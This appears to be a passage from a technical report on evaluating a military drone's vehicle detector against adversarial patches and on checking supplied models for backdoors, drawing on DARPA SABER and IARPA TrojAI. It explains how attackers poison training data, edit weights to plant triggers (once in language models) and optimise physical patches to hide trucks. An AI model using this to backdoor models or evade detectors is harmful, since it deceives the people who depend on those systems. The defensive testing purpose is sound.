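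Plotting performance against attack strength shows where a model starts to fail. One classifier in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) was 92 per cent accurate on clean images, 86 per cent at a limit of 1/255, 80 per cent at 2/255, 67 per cent at 4/255 and 43 per cent at 8/255. For the drone, testers could plot the miss rate against the patch's area and find the size at which the detector no longer meets the pass mark.

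### How a weak attack produces false confidence

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how easily researchers confuse the two when a defence obfuscates gradients, denying the attacker a useful gradient without fixing the model's errors. Rounding does this, as in the quantised models described earlier, and so does adding randomness to the input or passing it through so many layers that the gradient almost vanishes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the three researchers broke seven defences presented at a single 2018 conference.

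Attackers can bypass rounding by using a smooth copy of the model, as Huckelberry and colleagues did. They overcome randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs. Defences that use a random image-generating model to clean an image looked strong until researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough runs. Talluri suggests at least 50 runs per image.

Several odd results suggest obfuscated gradients. A black-box attack may outperform a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more about the model. A single large step may outperform many small ones, or random noise may cause errors that the gradient attack missed. The clearest check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the image. An attacker who can alter every pixel freely can replace the truck with bare road, so an attack that still fails on some images is flawed.

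Researchers often use AutoAttack to avoid these mistakes. It is a fixed set of four attacks, including a black-box attack that needs no gradient. Its developers, Croce and Hein, re-examined more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy under attack than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. A model that withstands AutoAttack may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Talluri notes that a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

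Another common mistake is to test a defended model with attacks that ignore the defence. A defence called LGS smooths parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in a patch. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it raised one detector's average precision from 46 to 81 per cent against patches computed without accounting for LGS. When Li and colleagues adapted the attack to LGS, a detector of the same type scored 24 per cent with the defence and 37 per cent without it. The two groups used different patches and images, so the difference between their results isn't an exact measure of what adaptation adds. Readers should treat a test result as provisional unless the report states that the attacker's calculation included the defence.

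Tests also overstate robustness when the attack stops too early. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, varied the number of steps in an attack on an undefended classifier of small photographs. One step succeeded on 84.4 per cent of images, 10 steps on 98.8, 20 on 99.8 and 60 on 99.9. If the success rate is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. A rate that has levelled off is reassuring only if the gradient is sound, because an attack with no gradient to follow also levels off.

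An attack's strength also depends on its starting point and loss function. *ARMOR* reports an attack on its own defended detector that reduced average confidence in cars to 0.62. Minimising the average score over the candidate boxes, rather than the highest score, brought it to 0.52. Starting the patch from random colours, rather than from a patch that had worked on the undefended model, brought it to 0.48, which is below the usual threshold. Testers who had run only the original attack would have overstated the detector's robustness.

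### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to make a model more robust. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model by searching for changes to the images that maximise its loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the changed images.

A variant called TRADES lets the developer set the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. According to *SORA* (2026), TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. A heavier penalty favours robustness. The published recommendation for small photographs is a penalty weight of 6. Talluri reports that some TRADES settings obscure the gradient, so testers need the checks above for adversarially trained models too.

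Adversarial training can make detectors much more robust. Li and colleagues trained a detector on images with small patches on the objects and faint changes across the whole picture. In a person-detection test, the training raised average precision under an adapted patch attack from 37 to 78 per cent, while the score on clean images fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. They also tried computed patterns that covered most of a person's clothing. The ordinary detector and ten defences that did not use adversarial training all scored 6 per cent or less, while the trained detector scored 60 against one pattern and 56 against another. These patterns are closer to the battalion's problem than small patches are, since the soldiers can paint a whole truck.

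Training on patches alone gave a score of 35 per cent against patches and less than 2 per cent against the clothing patterns. Adding faint changes across the whole image raised the score against patches to 73 per cent, but the scores against the clothing patterns to only about 25 and 20 per cent. Scores against clothing rose most when Li and colleagues also divided each training patch into small squares and kept only the half with the largest gradients, where the detector was most vulnerable. The results also varied with the detector's design. Against patches, a second detector improved only from 54 to 58 per cent, while a third improved from 2 to 56 per cent. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO detectors, which are common on small drones.

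Laboratory experiments can use large training sets, in one case 118,287 images, but a military developer may have only a few hundred from the area that matters. Adversarial training can fail with so few. *ARMOR* reports that it was highly unstable on 780 street images and gave poor results even without an attack. The paper's own method, which uses random patches and blacked-out backgrounds, lowered average confidence on clean images by 0.04 and raised confidence under a patch designed for the defended detector from 0.14 to 0.62.

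Research papers tend to understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, because they rarely give the accuracy of the same model without that training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the comparison for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers published up to 2024. Where Bunzel could match the design exactly, clean accuracy fell by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of attack. The most robust classifier of small photographs was right 93.6 per cent of the time on clean images and 75.3 per cent under attack, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5 per cent on clean images. Classifiers are a rough guide to detectors, whose losses range from 0.8 points in Li and colleagues' test to a 36 per cent fall for an earlier defence cited in *ARMOR*.

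Models may lose less clean accuracy with newer methods of adversarial training. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) presents one such method for models that work out where a picture was taken by matching it to stored pictures. Three rounds of plain adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of two of these models by 9.5 and 6.9 points, while the new method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. When the permitted loss was 5 points, the models trained with the new method reached 47 and 55 per cent accuracy under attack, and no version of plain training stayed within that limit. Plain training eventually made the models slightly more robust than the new method did, but they lost roughly three times as much clean accuracy.

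Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on what share of trucks carry patches. Suppose training raises the drone's miss rate on ordinary trucks from 5 to 10 per cent and lowers it on patched trucks from 80 to 40 per cent. The trained detector then misses fewer trucks overall only if more than one truck in nine is patched. A commander hunting for a single missile launcher might accept the training even if far fewer vehicles were patched, because an opponent would save its best pattern for the launcher.

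### Testing software

Testers rarely need to write these attacks themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that IBM started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, includes attacks and defences for altered inputs, corrupted training data and model copying. Talluri, comparing it with his own software, calls it the broadest library of its kind but notes that it doesn't organise a whole evaluation or check for obscured gradients.

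The American company Two Six Technologies built Armory to organise adversarial evaluation for GARD, a DARPA programme on defending AI against deception. Armory runs models, attacks and defences in standard software containers so that different teams can reproduce each other's results. GARD has finished, so a team considering Armory would need to check that it works with current versions of the libraries it needs.

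The Pentagon's AI office has its own set of tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). These open-source packages share an interface for models and datasets. One, HEART, adapts the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for military test teams and can attack detectors as well as classifiers. Another simulates natural changes in the image, such as blur. JATIC is a sensible place to start for the drone, but testers still have to write their own attacks against any new defence, because a library contains only attacks already programmed.

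### Cheaper and automated tests

At 60 milliseconds a step, a 60-step attack on each of the 108,000 images in an hour of the drone's video would take four and a half days. Hu and colleagues reduce the computing needed by attacking only images with a high enough score. The score is based on the importance of the class that the model predicts, the model's confidence, and how consistent the prediction stays when parts of the model are randomly switched off. In the images it attacks, their software alters only the pixels that most influenced the prediction.

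Skipping some images and changing only the more important pixels reportedly cut computing time by 80 to 97 per cent. A 60-step attack that changed only 40 per cent of the pixels still succeeded on 98.6 per cent of small colour photographs, but on only 83.1 per cent of clothing pictures. Most of the time saved must come from skipping images, because the attack computes the gradient for the whole image before it discards the less important pixels.

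Hu and colleagues tested classifiers on streams of 30,000 unrelated pictures, not detectors on video. Their overall score also deducts points for every attack on a class they had marked as unimportant, so a method that attacks everything was bound to score badly. More seriously for the drone, the software selects images in which the model already confidently predicts an important class. It would therefore tend to skip a truck that the detector only just finds, even though such a truck is the easiest to hide.

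The drone's testers know where the trucks are and can use those locations to choose images. If an hour includes 120 passes, attacking one image from each takes about seven minutes of computing.

Auto-ART automates more of the procedure. Before running any attacks, it checks the model's gradients for problems and estimates robustness from how far apart the model's internal representations of different classes are. It then runs attacks that limit changes to the input in different ways, because a model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when a few pixels change a lot.

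Talluri tested ten classifiers of small photographs that their developers had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Adding other kinds of change reduced accuracy under attack by 12.3 percentage points on average, and by 23.5 points under the worst kind. The classifiers did worst against attacks that limit the total change to an image, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. A patch also concentrates change in a small part of the image, so the drone's testers can learn little about patches from a good score against faint changes.

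The evidence for the quick checks is weaker. The gradient check flagged 92 per cent of 12 set-ups known to have obscured gradients, but Talluri chose its threshold to reach that figure on the same 12. As he defines it, the check flags unusually large gradients, so it could miss a quantised model whose gradients are zero. The robustness estimate ranked the ten classifiers, none of them a detector, in nearly the same order as AutoAttack did, but he had set its bands using those ten. He claims the estimate is about 30 times faster than a full AutoAttack run, which he puts at 360 seconds in one place and between 1,080 and 5,420 seconds in another. A test team could use these checks to decide which of several candidate detectors to attack first, but would still have to run the full attacks on the one it meant to field.

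## Field trials with physical attacks

An attack pattern that hides a truck from a detector in the laboratory may be much less effective in the field. In the laboratory, software pastes the pattern into a stored image, so the detector receives exactly the pixels that the attacker computed. Printing the pattern, attaching it to a truck and photographing it from the air with a moving camera all change those pixels.

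### Why attacks weaken outdoors

Distance removes most of the detail an attacker can use. Suppose the illustrative drone's lens covers an angle of 60 degrees. From 100 metres up, the image is 115 metres across and each pixel covers 18 centimetres of ground, so a truck roof measuring 2.5 by 6 metres fills about 460 pixels. From 300 metres, each pixel covers about 54 centimetres, so the roof fills about 51 pixels and any detail much smaller than half a metre blends into its surroundings.

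The viewing angle also matters. The roof looks half as deep to a camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizontal as it does from directly above. Movement adds blur. A drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 15 centimetres while the shutter is open for a hundredth of a second, a distance that covers less than one pixel in an image taken from 100 metres. In dim light the shutter may stay open for a thirtieth of a second, and the pattern smears across almost three pixels.

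Sunlight, shade and automatic exposure shift the colours of a printed adversarial patch in the camera image, and printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Cameras also vary in how they process images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites evidence that these differences can strongly affect whether an attack works.

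Video compression discards fine detail, including some of the adversarial pattern. A detector on board the drone may receive each image before compression, while a detector at headquarters receives it afterwards. Testers who record compressed video and run the on-board detector on it later could therefore underestimate the attack's effect on that detector.

### Optimising over many views

To compensate, attackers look for the pattern with the lowest average score across many simulated views, as they do for laboratory patches. The views vary randomly in size, rotation, brightness and contrast.

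Suppose an untreated truck scores 0.9 and the attacker simulates five views. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 in one view but only to 0.8 in the other four, an average of 0.66. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 in all five, so the software selects B for its lower average. B should also keep working despite small differences between the simulation and the field, but it may fail in conditions that the attacker didn't simulate or simulated badly.

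Simulating more conditions when designing a physical attack doesn't always make it more effective. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares patterns for hiding cars, computed with and without artificial rain, snow, fog and autumn colours. On pictures of a street, a pattern computed without weather cut the objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, by 71 per cent. One computed with weather cut it by 60 per cent. The first pattern also did better when the test pictures had artificial weather.

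Woo and Lee ran similar laboratory tests and also concluded that simulated weather did not help the attacker. But in all six of their comparisons, patterns computed with simulated weather reduced mean average precision slightly further than those computed without it. For a pattern on the car, for example, it fell to 4.1 per cent instead of 6.0. Whether simulated weather helps the attacker therefore depends on the measure used, and neither paper reports an outdoor test of the weather-trained patterns.

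### Experiments from the air

Early work tested aerial patches only on digital images. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), researchers inserted patches into overhead pictures of aircraft. One pattern worked on several types of aircraft, and similarly sized patches of random noise had much less effect. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), the researchers also varied the size, position, number and conspicuousness of the patches. They left testing printed patches on real aircraft for future work.

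Du and colleagues had full access to a YOLOv3 car detector that they had adapted to overhead images. They computed adversarial patterns for two places in advance and printed them. They then filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Three cars carried the patterns, in sun or shade, and some of the cars were moving. In the street, the researchers also tried a pattern on the ground around the car.

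The table gives the reduction in the objectness score, in per cent. The field column shows the range across cars and conditions.

| Place and pattern | Random pattern, laboratory | Computed pattern, laboratory | Computed pattern, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the car | 29 | 71 | 66 to 80 |
| Street, around the car | 22 | 81 | 25 to 57 |
| Car park, on the car | 51 | 88 | 25 to 79 |

The attack clearly still worked in some conditions after printing and photography. If a car normally scores 0.9, the largest reduction would leave it at about 0.18, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually miss it. The smallest would leave it at 0.67, and the detector would usually still report it. Nine of the 11 combinations of car, pattern and conditions would bring the average score below 0.5. Even with a low average, the car can still score highly in some images, and tracking software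 may need only a few of those.

Of the two street patterns, the one around the car did better than the one on the car in the laboratory's computer tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee attribute this to the steadier visibility of a pattern on the car. Testers who relied on the laboratory results to choose a pattern for the field would have picked the one that was weaker outdoors.

The trial was also very small. At 25 images a second, its 7,351 images amount to less than five minutes of video, and the street footage without patterns lasts 21 seconds. The white car lost about 71 per cent of its score in the sunny street and 25 per cent in the sunny car park, but the height, the background and the pattern all differed between the two places, so it is unclear which of them caused the difference. Du and colleagues say they could not try every combination because they needed aviation approval and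 staff, and because outdoor conditions changed.

The field trial did not test random patterns, so some of the effect it measured may have come simply from covering part of the car. In the laboratory tests on car park pictures, random patterns cut the score by 51 per cent, more than the computed patterns did on two of the three cars in the real car park. This comparison is rough because the laboratory and field measures differ slightly.

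Woo and Lee's paper, published five years later, reports field results that exactly match those of Du and colleagues, including the number of images, so it adds no new outdoor evidence. RAND's flights over a Jeep do add new evidence. The patches RAND tested stopped working above roughly 30 metres, whereas the patterns on cars still had an effect at 40 and 60 metres. The cameras, patterns and detectors were different, so testers should record how many pixels the pattern fills as well as the height.

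### Computed patterns, camouflage and decoys

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* suggests that patches are more practical than camouflage nets, because a small patch can hide a whole aircraft from a detector. But the experiment compared computed patches with random noise, not with nets. A net can also hide an aircraft from people, which a patch probably can't do if it leaves most of the aircraft visible.

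Random patterns are a useful stand-in for crude camouflage, and they worked surprisingly well in Woo and Lee's laboratory tests. The detector's mean average precision was 56 per cent with nothing on the cars, 20 per cent with a random pattern on the car and 6 per cent with a computed one. The random pattern therefore caused a drop of 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed pattern. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the computation, which fits their results for patterns beside the car better than those for patterns on it. Beside the car, a random pattern cut the score only to 40 per cent, while a computed one cut it to 11 per cent.

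For the drone, testers could compare four groups of trucks: untreated, under ordinary camouflage, with a random pattern, and with a computed pattern. They should show analysts the same footage, because a conspicuous pattern may hide a truck from the detector but draw a person's attention. If the opponent's aim is to move a convoy, testers should give less credit to camouflage that slows the trucks or works only while they are parked.

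Decoys have their own limit in the pass mark, and testers can also time how long the analyst takes to reject each one. A decoy that fools the detector but takes the analyst only five seconds to reject does little harm, unless the opponent can put out hundreds.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the largest public plan for testing such attacks in military conditions. The programme's web page, *SABER*, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reports that researchers had full access to the model in most earlier demonstrations. The agency wants to build an exemplary red team for AI systems and a process that the armed forces can keep using.

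The red team may combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, hypothesises that a team with these techniques can assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, said that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an opponent could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the links between them.

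Every attack has to harm the AI itself. Placing a patch in the scene counts, and so does hacking a camera to corrupt the images that reach a model, but a cyber attack on the other side's command posts does not.

SABER tests two existing systems. The first is a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the red team tries to lower its average speed. The second is a drone that can continue a reconnaissance or strike mission when electronic attack cuts off its human operator, and the red team tries to make the mission fail. Bastian's slides list optical and thermal cameras, laser ranging (lidar), radar and satellite navigation for the ground vehicle. The drone has an optical camera and possibly a thermal one. A prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, and DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness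 (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider several.

The agency also plans to vary what the attackers know, giving them white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Grey-box access normally means partial knowledge of the internals, and hidden-box access apparently means the attackers cannot even query the model. The comparison could show whether secrecy protects a battlefield system any better than it protected RAND's image classifier. The agency also intends to test poisoned training data and examine how hard each attack is to notice.

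Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Each experiment takes at least a week. The first mainly establishes how well the system and the red team perform, and later ones should show the team improving. Bastian's slides measure its effectiveness as:

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, measured on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to one. The target is for R to be 10, 20 and 40 per cent above its starting value in the second, third and fourth experiments.

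Suppose the vehicle's average speed falls by half, so P is 0.5, while T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the team later does the same damage in half the time, T falls to 0.2 and R rises to 3.0. The team has met the 20 per cent target, although the vehicle loses no more speed than before. A commander would therefore need to see P, T and C separately. The slides also call 1/R a proxy for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging, so a lower value means greater risk.

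The programme should last 24 months, and DARPA told bidders to expect it to start in early November 2025. On that schedule, the ground exercise would run from about March to November 2026 and the drone exercise would begin in December. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The exercises require a secret clearance and the agency must approve publications, so detailed findings may never become public. SABER's scope does not include making the tested systems more robust, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners.

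SABER's drone exercise also differs from a test of the illustrative drone because it mainly measures whether the autonomous mission succeeds. A mission could succeed even if the detector missed several trucks, so testers of an ISR system would need to record what reached the analyst as well.

### The Army's flight test at Yuma

The Army's aided target recognition software is closer to the illustrative drone's detector. Earlier Pentagon research on such software focused on Army ground vehicles, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. The Army now wants small drones to find threats automatically and report them to an infantry squad, so that no soldier has to steer the aircraft.

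ExecutiveGov reports that, before the flight at Yuma, the Army's researchers are combining the software with another centre's drone-teaming software to see how it works across groups of aircraft. There appears to be no public report that the flight has taken place, and ExecutiveGov does not describe it as an adversarial test. The flight could still show how well the software handles ordinary concealment. To test it against deliberate deception, the Army would have to add passes over vehicles prepared by a red team.

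### Designing a trial

The simplest useful trial compares passes over trucks with and without an adversarial pattern. Testers fly the passes in matched pairs, with the same truck, route, height and camera settings. They leave only a few minutes between the two passes so that a change in the light isn't mistaken for an effect of the pattern. They should also rotate the pattern among trucks, because a white truck may be easier to find than a green one with or without a pattern.

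The team tosses a coin to decide which pass of each pair comes first. If it always flew over the untreated truck first, it would always fly over the treated truck in later light and with a more tired crew. Changing a treatment takes time, so a team may prefer to randomise blocks of several passes, but it then has to analyse each block as a group.

Operators should not know which truck carries the adversarial pattern. A pilot who knows may linger over that truck, and an analyst may look harder for it. Anyone watching the colour video can see the pattern, so the drone can fly a preset route and the analyst can work from the map alone until scoring is complete. A separate scorer compares the map with position recorders on the trucks, using a rule the testers wrote before the first flight, such as counting a detection if it falls within 20 metres of the truck's true position. Random patterns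 also help, because the crew who fit the patterns need not know which ones a computer optimised.

Suppose the detector finds 34 of 40 untreated trucks and 22 of 40 treated ones. The detection rates are 85 and 55 per cent, a drop of 30 percentage points. For two independent groups, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.85 × 0.15/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40) = 0.097

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 19 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 49 points. The treatment very probably hides some trucks, but the trial is too small to show whether this is a nuisance or a serious weakness. Halving the margin would take about four times as many trucks.

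Matching passes in pairs can narrow the interval without adding passes. Suppose the 80 passes form 40 pairs. The detector finds both trucks in 20 pairs, neither in 4, only the untreated truck in 14 and only the treated one in 2. The drop in detection is still 30 points, but the paired calculation gives an interval of about 13 to 47 points. The interval is narrower because pairing removes some of the variation that affects both passes.

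If the trial adds 40 trucks with a random pattern and the detector finds 27, the computed pattern has hidden five more trucks than the random one. That is a difference of 12.5 percentage points, but with independent groups the confidence interval runs from about −9 to 34. The trial would therefore show that a computed pattern hides trucks, but not that the computation helped. Testers would need about 235 trucks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. They might reasonably decide that the question isn't worth the flying hours, since the commander fails to see the hidden trucks whether or not the computation helped.

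These calculations again treat each pass as an independent trial. If all the passes use the same three trucks, testers should also report how the results differed between trucks.

When a printed pattern fails to hide a truck outdoors, testers can investigate why by pasting a digital copy of the pattern onto the untreated truck in the same footage. If the copy hides the truck, the pattern lost its effect in printing or photography, and a more careful opponent might avoid that loss. If the copy also fails, the pattern was probably unsuited to that view. For this check, the drone should record uncompressed images, along with the height, angle and exposure.

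### Combining simulation, scale models and flights

Flight trials are too expensive to use for every question. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that testers should combine evidence from models and trials of differing realism. The Pentagon finds this difficult because different organisations, with different aims, run the contractor, developmental and operational tests.

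Testers can simulate thousands of heights, angles and lighting conditions in a night to help choose which ones to test in flight. Scale models let them test a printed pattern with a real camera at low cost. A truck at one-fiftieth scale is about 12 centimetres long, and a camera two metres above it captures the same view as one 100 metres above the real truck. Testers can turn the model and move a lamp all day without requesting airspace.

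*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports digital attacks that cut average precision by up to 88 per cent with access to the model and 85 per cent without. In reduced-scale physical experiments, patches also fooled the detectors. Such experiments capture the effects of printing and the camera lens, but almost none of the effects of the atmosphere. There is no haze across two metres of indoor air, a lamp lights a scene differently from the sun, and a plastic truck has no engine heat for a thermal camera to detect.

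Test flights show how accurate cheaper methods such as simulation are. Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 passes over trucks with an adversarial pattern and predicts a miss rate of 40 per cent. Testers then fly 100 of those passes, chosen at random. The simulator predicted 42 misses in this sample, but the real detector misses 52 trucks. The simulator therefore underestimated the sample's miss rate by 10 percentage points, and adding those points to the original 40 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 50 per cent for all 10,000 passes.

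The gain in precision depends on how often the simulator correctly predicts the result of individual passes. If it disagrees with the flights on 20 of the 100, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 9 points, hardly better than the 10 points from the flights alone. If it disagrees on 10, the margin falls to about 6. The correction applies only to this pattern and to the range of conditions from which the testers drew the flights. A simulator that predicts misses well in dry summer light may be badly wrong over snow.

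## Checking a supplied model for backdoors

In field trials, testers look for patterns that exploit the detector's accidental weaknesses. Someone who tampers with the detector before delivery can choose both the weakness and the pattern that triggers it. The battalion in the threat model could not do this, but its government could, so testers should also check the supplied model for backdoors.

The main public evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see the training data or control the training.

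### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The most common method in the research literature is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters some of the training data. For the illustrative drone, an attacker could paste an orange panel onto the bonnets of trucks in some of the training images and delete the boxes around those trucks. Training then penalises the detector for reporting trucks with orange panels, so it learns not to report them. The attacker can also add correctly labelled cars and buses with the same panel, so that the panel affects only trucks. TrojAI's testers did this with many of their image classifiers.

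In the programme's object detectors, a trigger could delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its class. One detector missed the zebra that carried the trigger but found all the others in the picture. Some triggers affected only the object they were on, while others affected every object of a class and could be placed in the background. With the second kind, one panel beside a road could hide a whole column from the detector.

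Poisoned images don't have to look suspicious. Reese and colleagues describe some attacks that leave every label correct and others that change only the labels. In the second kind, the attacker picks existing images that share a feature, such as a red car, and relabels them.

An attacker who has the finished model file can plant a backdoor by editing the parameters directly, without touching the training data. In one experiment on language models, researchers did this with 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each, and in many cases the triggers worked almost every time.

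### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test set reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. If the trigger is an orange panel and no truck in the acceptance test has one, the detector's miss rate will be the same as if the backdoor did not exist, even if the test data is independent. Cruder poisoning is easier to notice. ExecutiveGov cites a finding that poisoning 3 per cent of the training data cut a model's accuracy by 11 per cent, a loss that an ordinary test could detect.

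Testers cannot try every possible trigger. An eight-by-eight grid whose cells can each be one of four colours has 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible patterns. Near matches may also set off the backdoor, which improves the odds of finding it, but the trigger could instead be a shape, a tint across the whole picture or a panel in one particular position.

### How TrojAI tested backdoor scanners

TrojAI paid research teams to write scanners, programs that estimate the probability that a model contains a backdoor. To test the scanners, organisers led by NIST trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They tried to make the models accurate on ordinary inputs, since a scanner might otherwise flag a badly trained model as backdoored.

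Each round covered one task, such as recognising road signs or detecting objects. The organisers kept a test set of models hidden and published others, labelled by whether they contained a backdoor, so that teams could develop their scanners. Teams submitted their scanners in a sealed package, which NIST ran on its own computers without a network connection. Most rounds also had a second hidden set to show whether teams had tuned their scanners to the first through repeated submissions.

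The organisers first scored the probabilities with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their scanners' confidence levels, so the programme changed its main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

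### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's parameters, or weights. Weight analysis looks for traces of this change without running the model on any images. The tester gathers many clean and backdoored models of a similar design. For each layer of each model, software calculates summary figures such as the average weight, the spread and the largest values. It then trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones by these figures, and applies the classifier to the supplied model.

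A simpler version needs only the last layer of a classifier. If a trigger turns every object into a "bus", the bus class has to accept a much wider range of internal features than the others, which tends to give it unusually large positive weights. Suppose the weights for five classes add up to 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.0. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives 2.4/2.9, or 0.83. This exceeds the usual 95 per cent limit of 0.71 for five values, so the fifth class should be tested further.

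Weight analysis worked best on small models when the teams had plenty of examples to learn from. It became less reliable as models grew, because a large network doing a simple task has many spare weights across which a backdoor can be spread. Reese and colleagues also warn that pruning and quantisation can hide a backdoor's traces or produce similar ones. The drone's testers should therefore ask for the uncompressed detector as well and scan both versions, since some backdoors become active only after quantisation.

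How well a scanner can compare models' weights also depends on how the supplier trained the model. It can compare weights position by position across models fine-tuned from the same public starting point, but not across models trained from random starting values, because equivalent parts end up in different places. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of small digit classifiers trained from scratch. For a set of classifiers fine-tuned from existing models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it removed useful information about position.

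### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the pattern that causes it. As in the laboratory patch attack, software computes a patch that makes the detector classify trucks as buses, but it also tries to keep the patch small. It then repeats this for other pairs of classes. If most pairs need a patch of 400 pixels but changing trucks to buses takes only 40, somebody may have trained a backdoor into the model. To look for the orange-panel backdoor, the software would have to search for patches that make the detector miss trucks.

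Object detectors make the search much longer. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, and each image has thousands of candidate boxes. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while one TrojAI round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from a team led by Purdue University, brought the time down to a few hundred seconds in three stages:

1. It uses a few clean images to select the pairs of classes most likely to be involved.
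2. It optimises a patch for each pair, at first against all the boxes and then only against those that respond most strongly. It keeps the patch to a polygon, because a sticker or panel on a real object usually has a simple outline.
3. It checks how often the finished patch works and how confident the detector is in the wrong class.

The last stage is difficult because the patches ODSCAN recovers from backdoored detectors often succeed only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and patches computed for clean detectors can also succeed more than half the time. The success rate for backdoored detectors is this low because the recovered pattern rarely matches the real trigger exactly.

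Trigger inversion needs access to the model's internals, some clean images and a lot of computation for each model. It works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It can fail if several triggers lead to the same class or the trigger resembles ordinary scenery. Attackers can also train a backdoor so that the gradient no longer leads towards it.

### Results for object detectors

TrojAI held two object-detection rounds, with 432 models in August 2022 and 486 in February 2023. The first used two detector designs and one image collection. The second used three designs and several collections, which is closer to what a buyer faces. The table gives the AUC of several scanners; a dash means Reese and colleagues give no figure.

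| Scanner | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis, simple linear classifier | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Weight analysis, histograms of the weights | 0.88 | – |
| Weight analysis, statistics for each layer | – | 0.75 |
| Trigger inversion (ODSCAN) | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The linear classifier did as well as trigger inversion in the first round and little better than guessing in the second. Other settings raised its second-round score only to 0.56. Weight analysis also lost its usual speed advantage, because the scanner that scored 0.75 took more than 34 hours to check the models.

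Trigger inversion is the better of the two for the drone, although its score comes from a single round in which the triggers were patch-like and half the models were backdoored. An AUC of 0.93 also doesn't determine how many clean models a scanner would flag, which depends on where the tester sets the alarm threshold.

### Scanners that overfit

Scanners can overfit to the models they were developed on. NIST tested scanners from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's scanner did well on models from the December 2020 round, for which the team wrote it, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's scanners transferred better with each round, so the problem is not inevitable.

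Some scanners also failed within a single round. In February 2021, three successive submissions from one team scored very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so the team had not tuned its scanners to the first set through repeated submissions.

In two rounds that the organisers analysed, a classifier that used the outputs of several teams' scanners did better than any classifier that used outputs from only one team.

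A buyer should therefore test the scanner before relying on it. The drone's testers could train clean copies of a similar detector, plant several kinds of backdoor in others, and see which ones the scanner flags. By the 3/n rule, the scanner would have to check 60 clean copies without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Training that many detectors is expensive, but the testers would otherwise have to guess the rate.

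### Natural trojans

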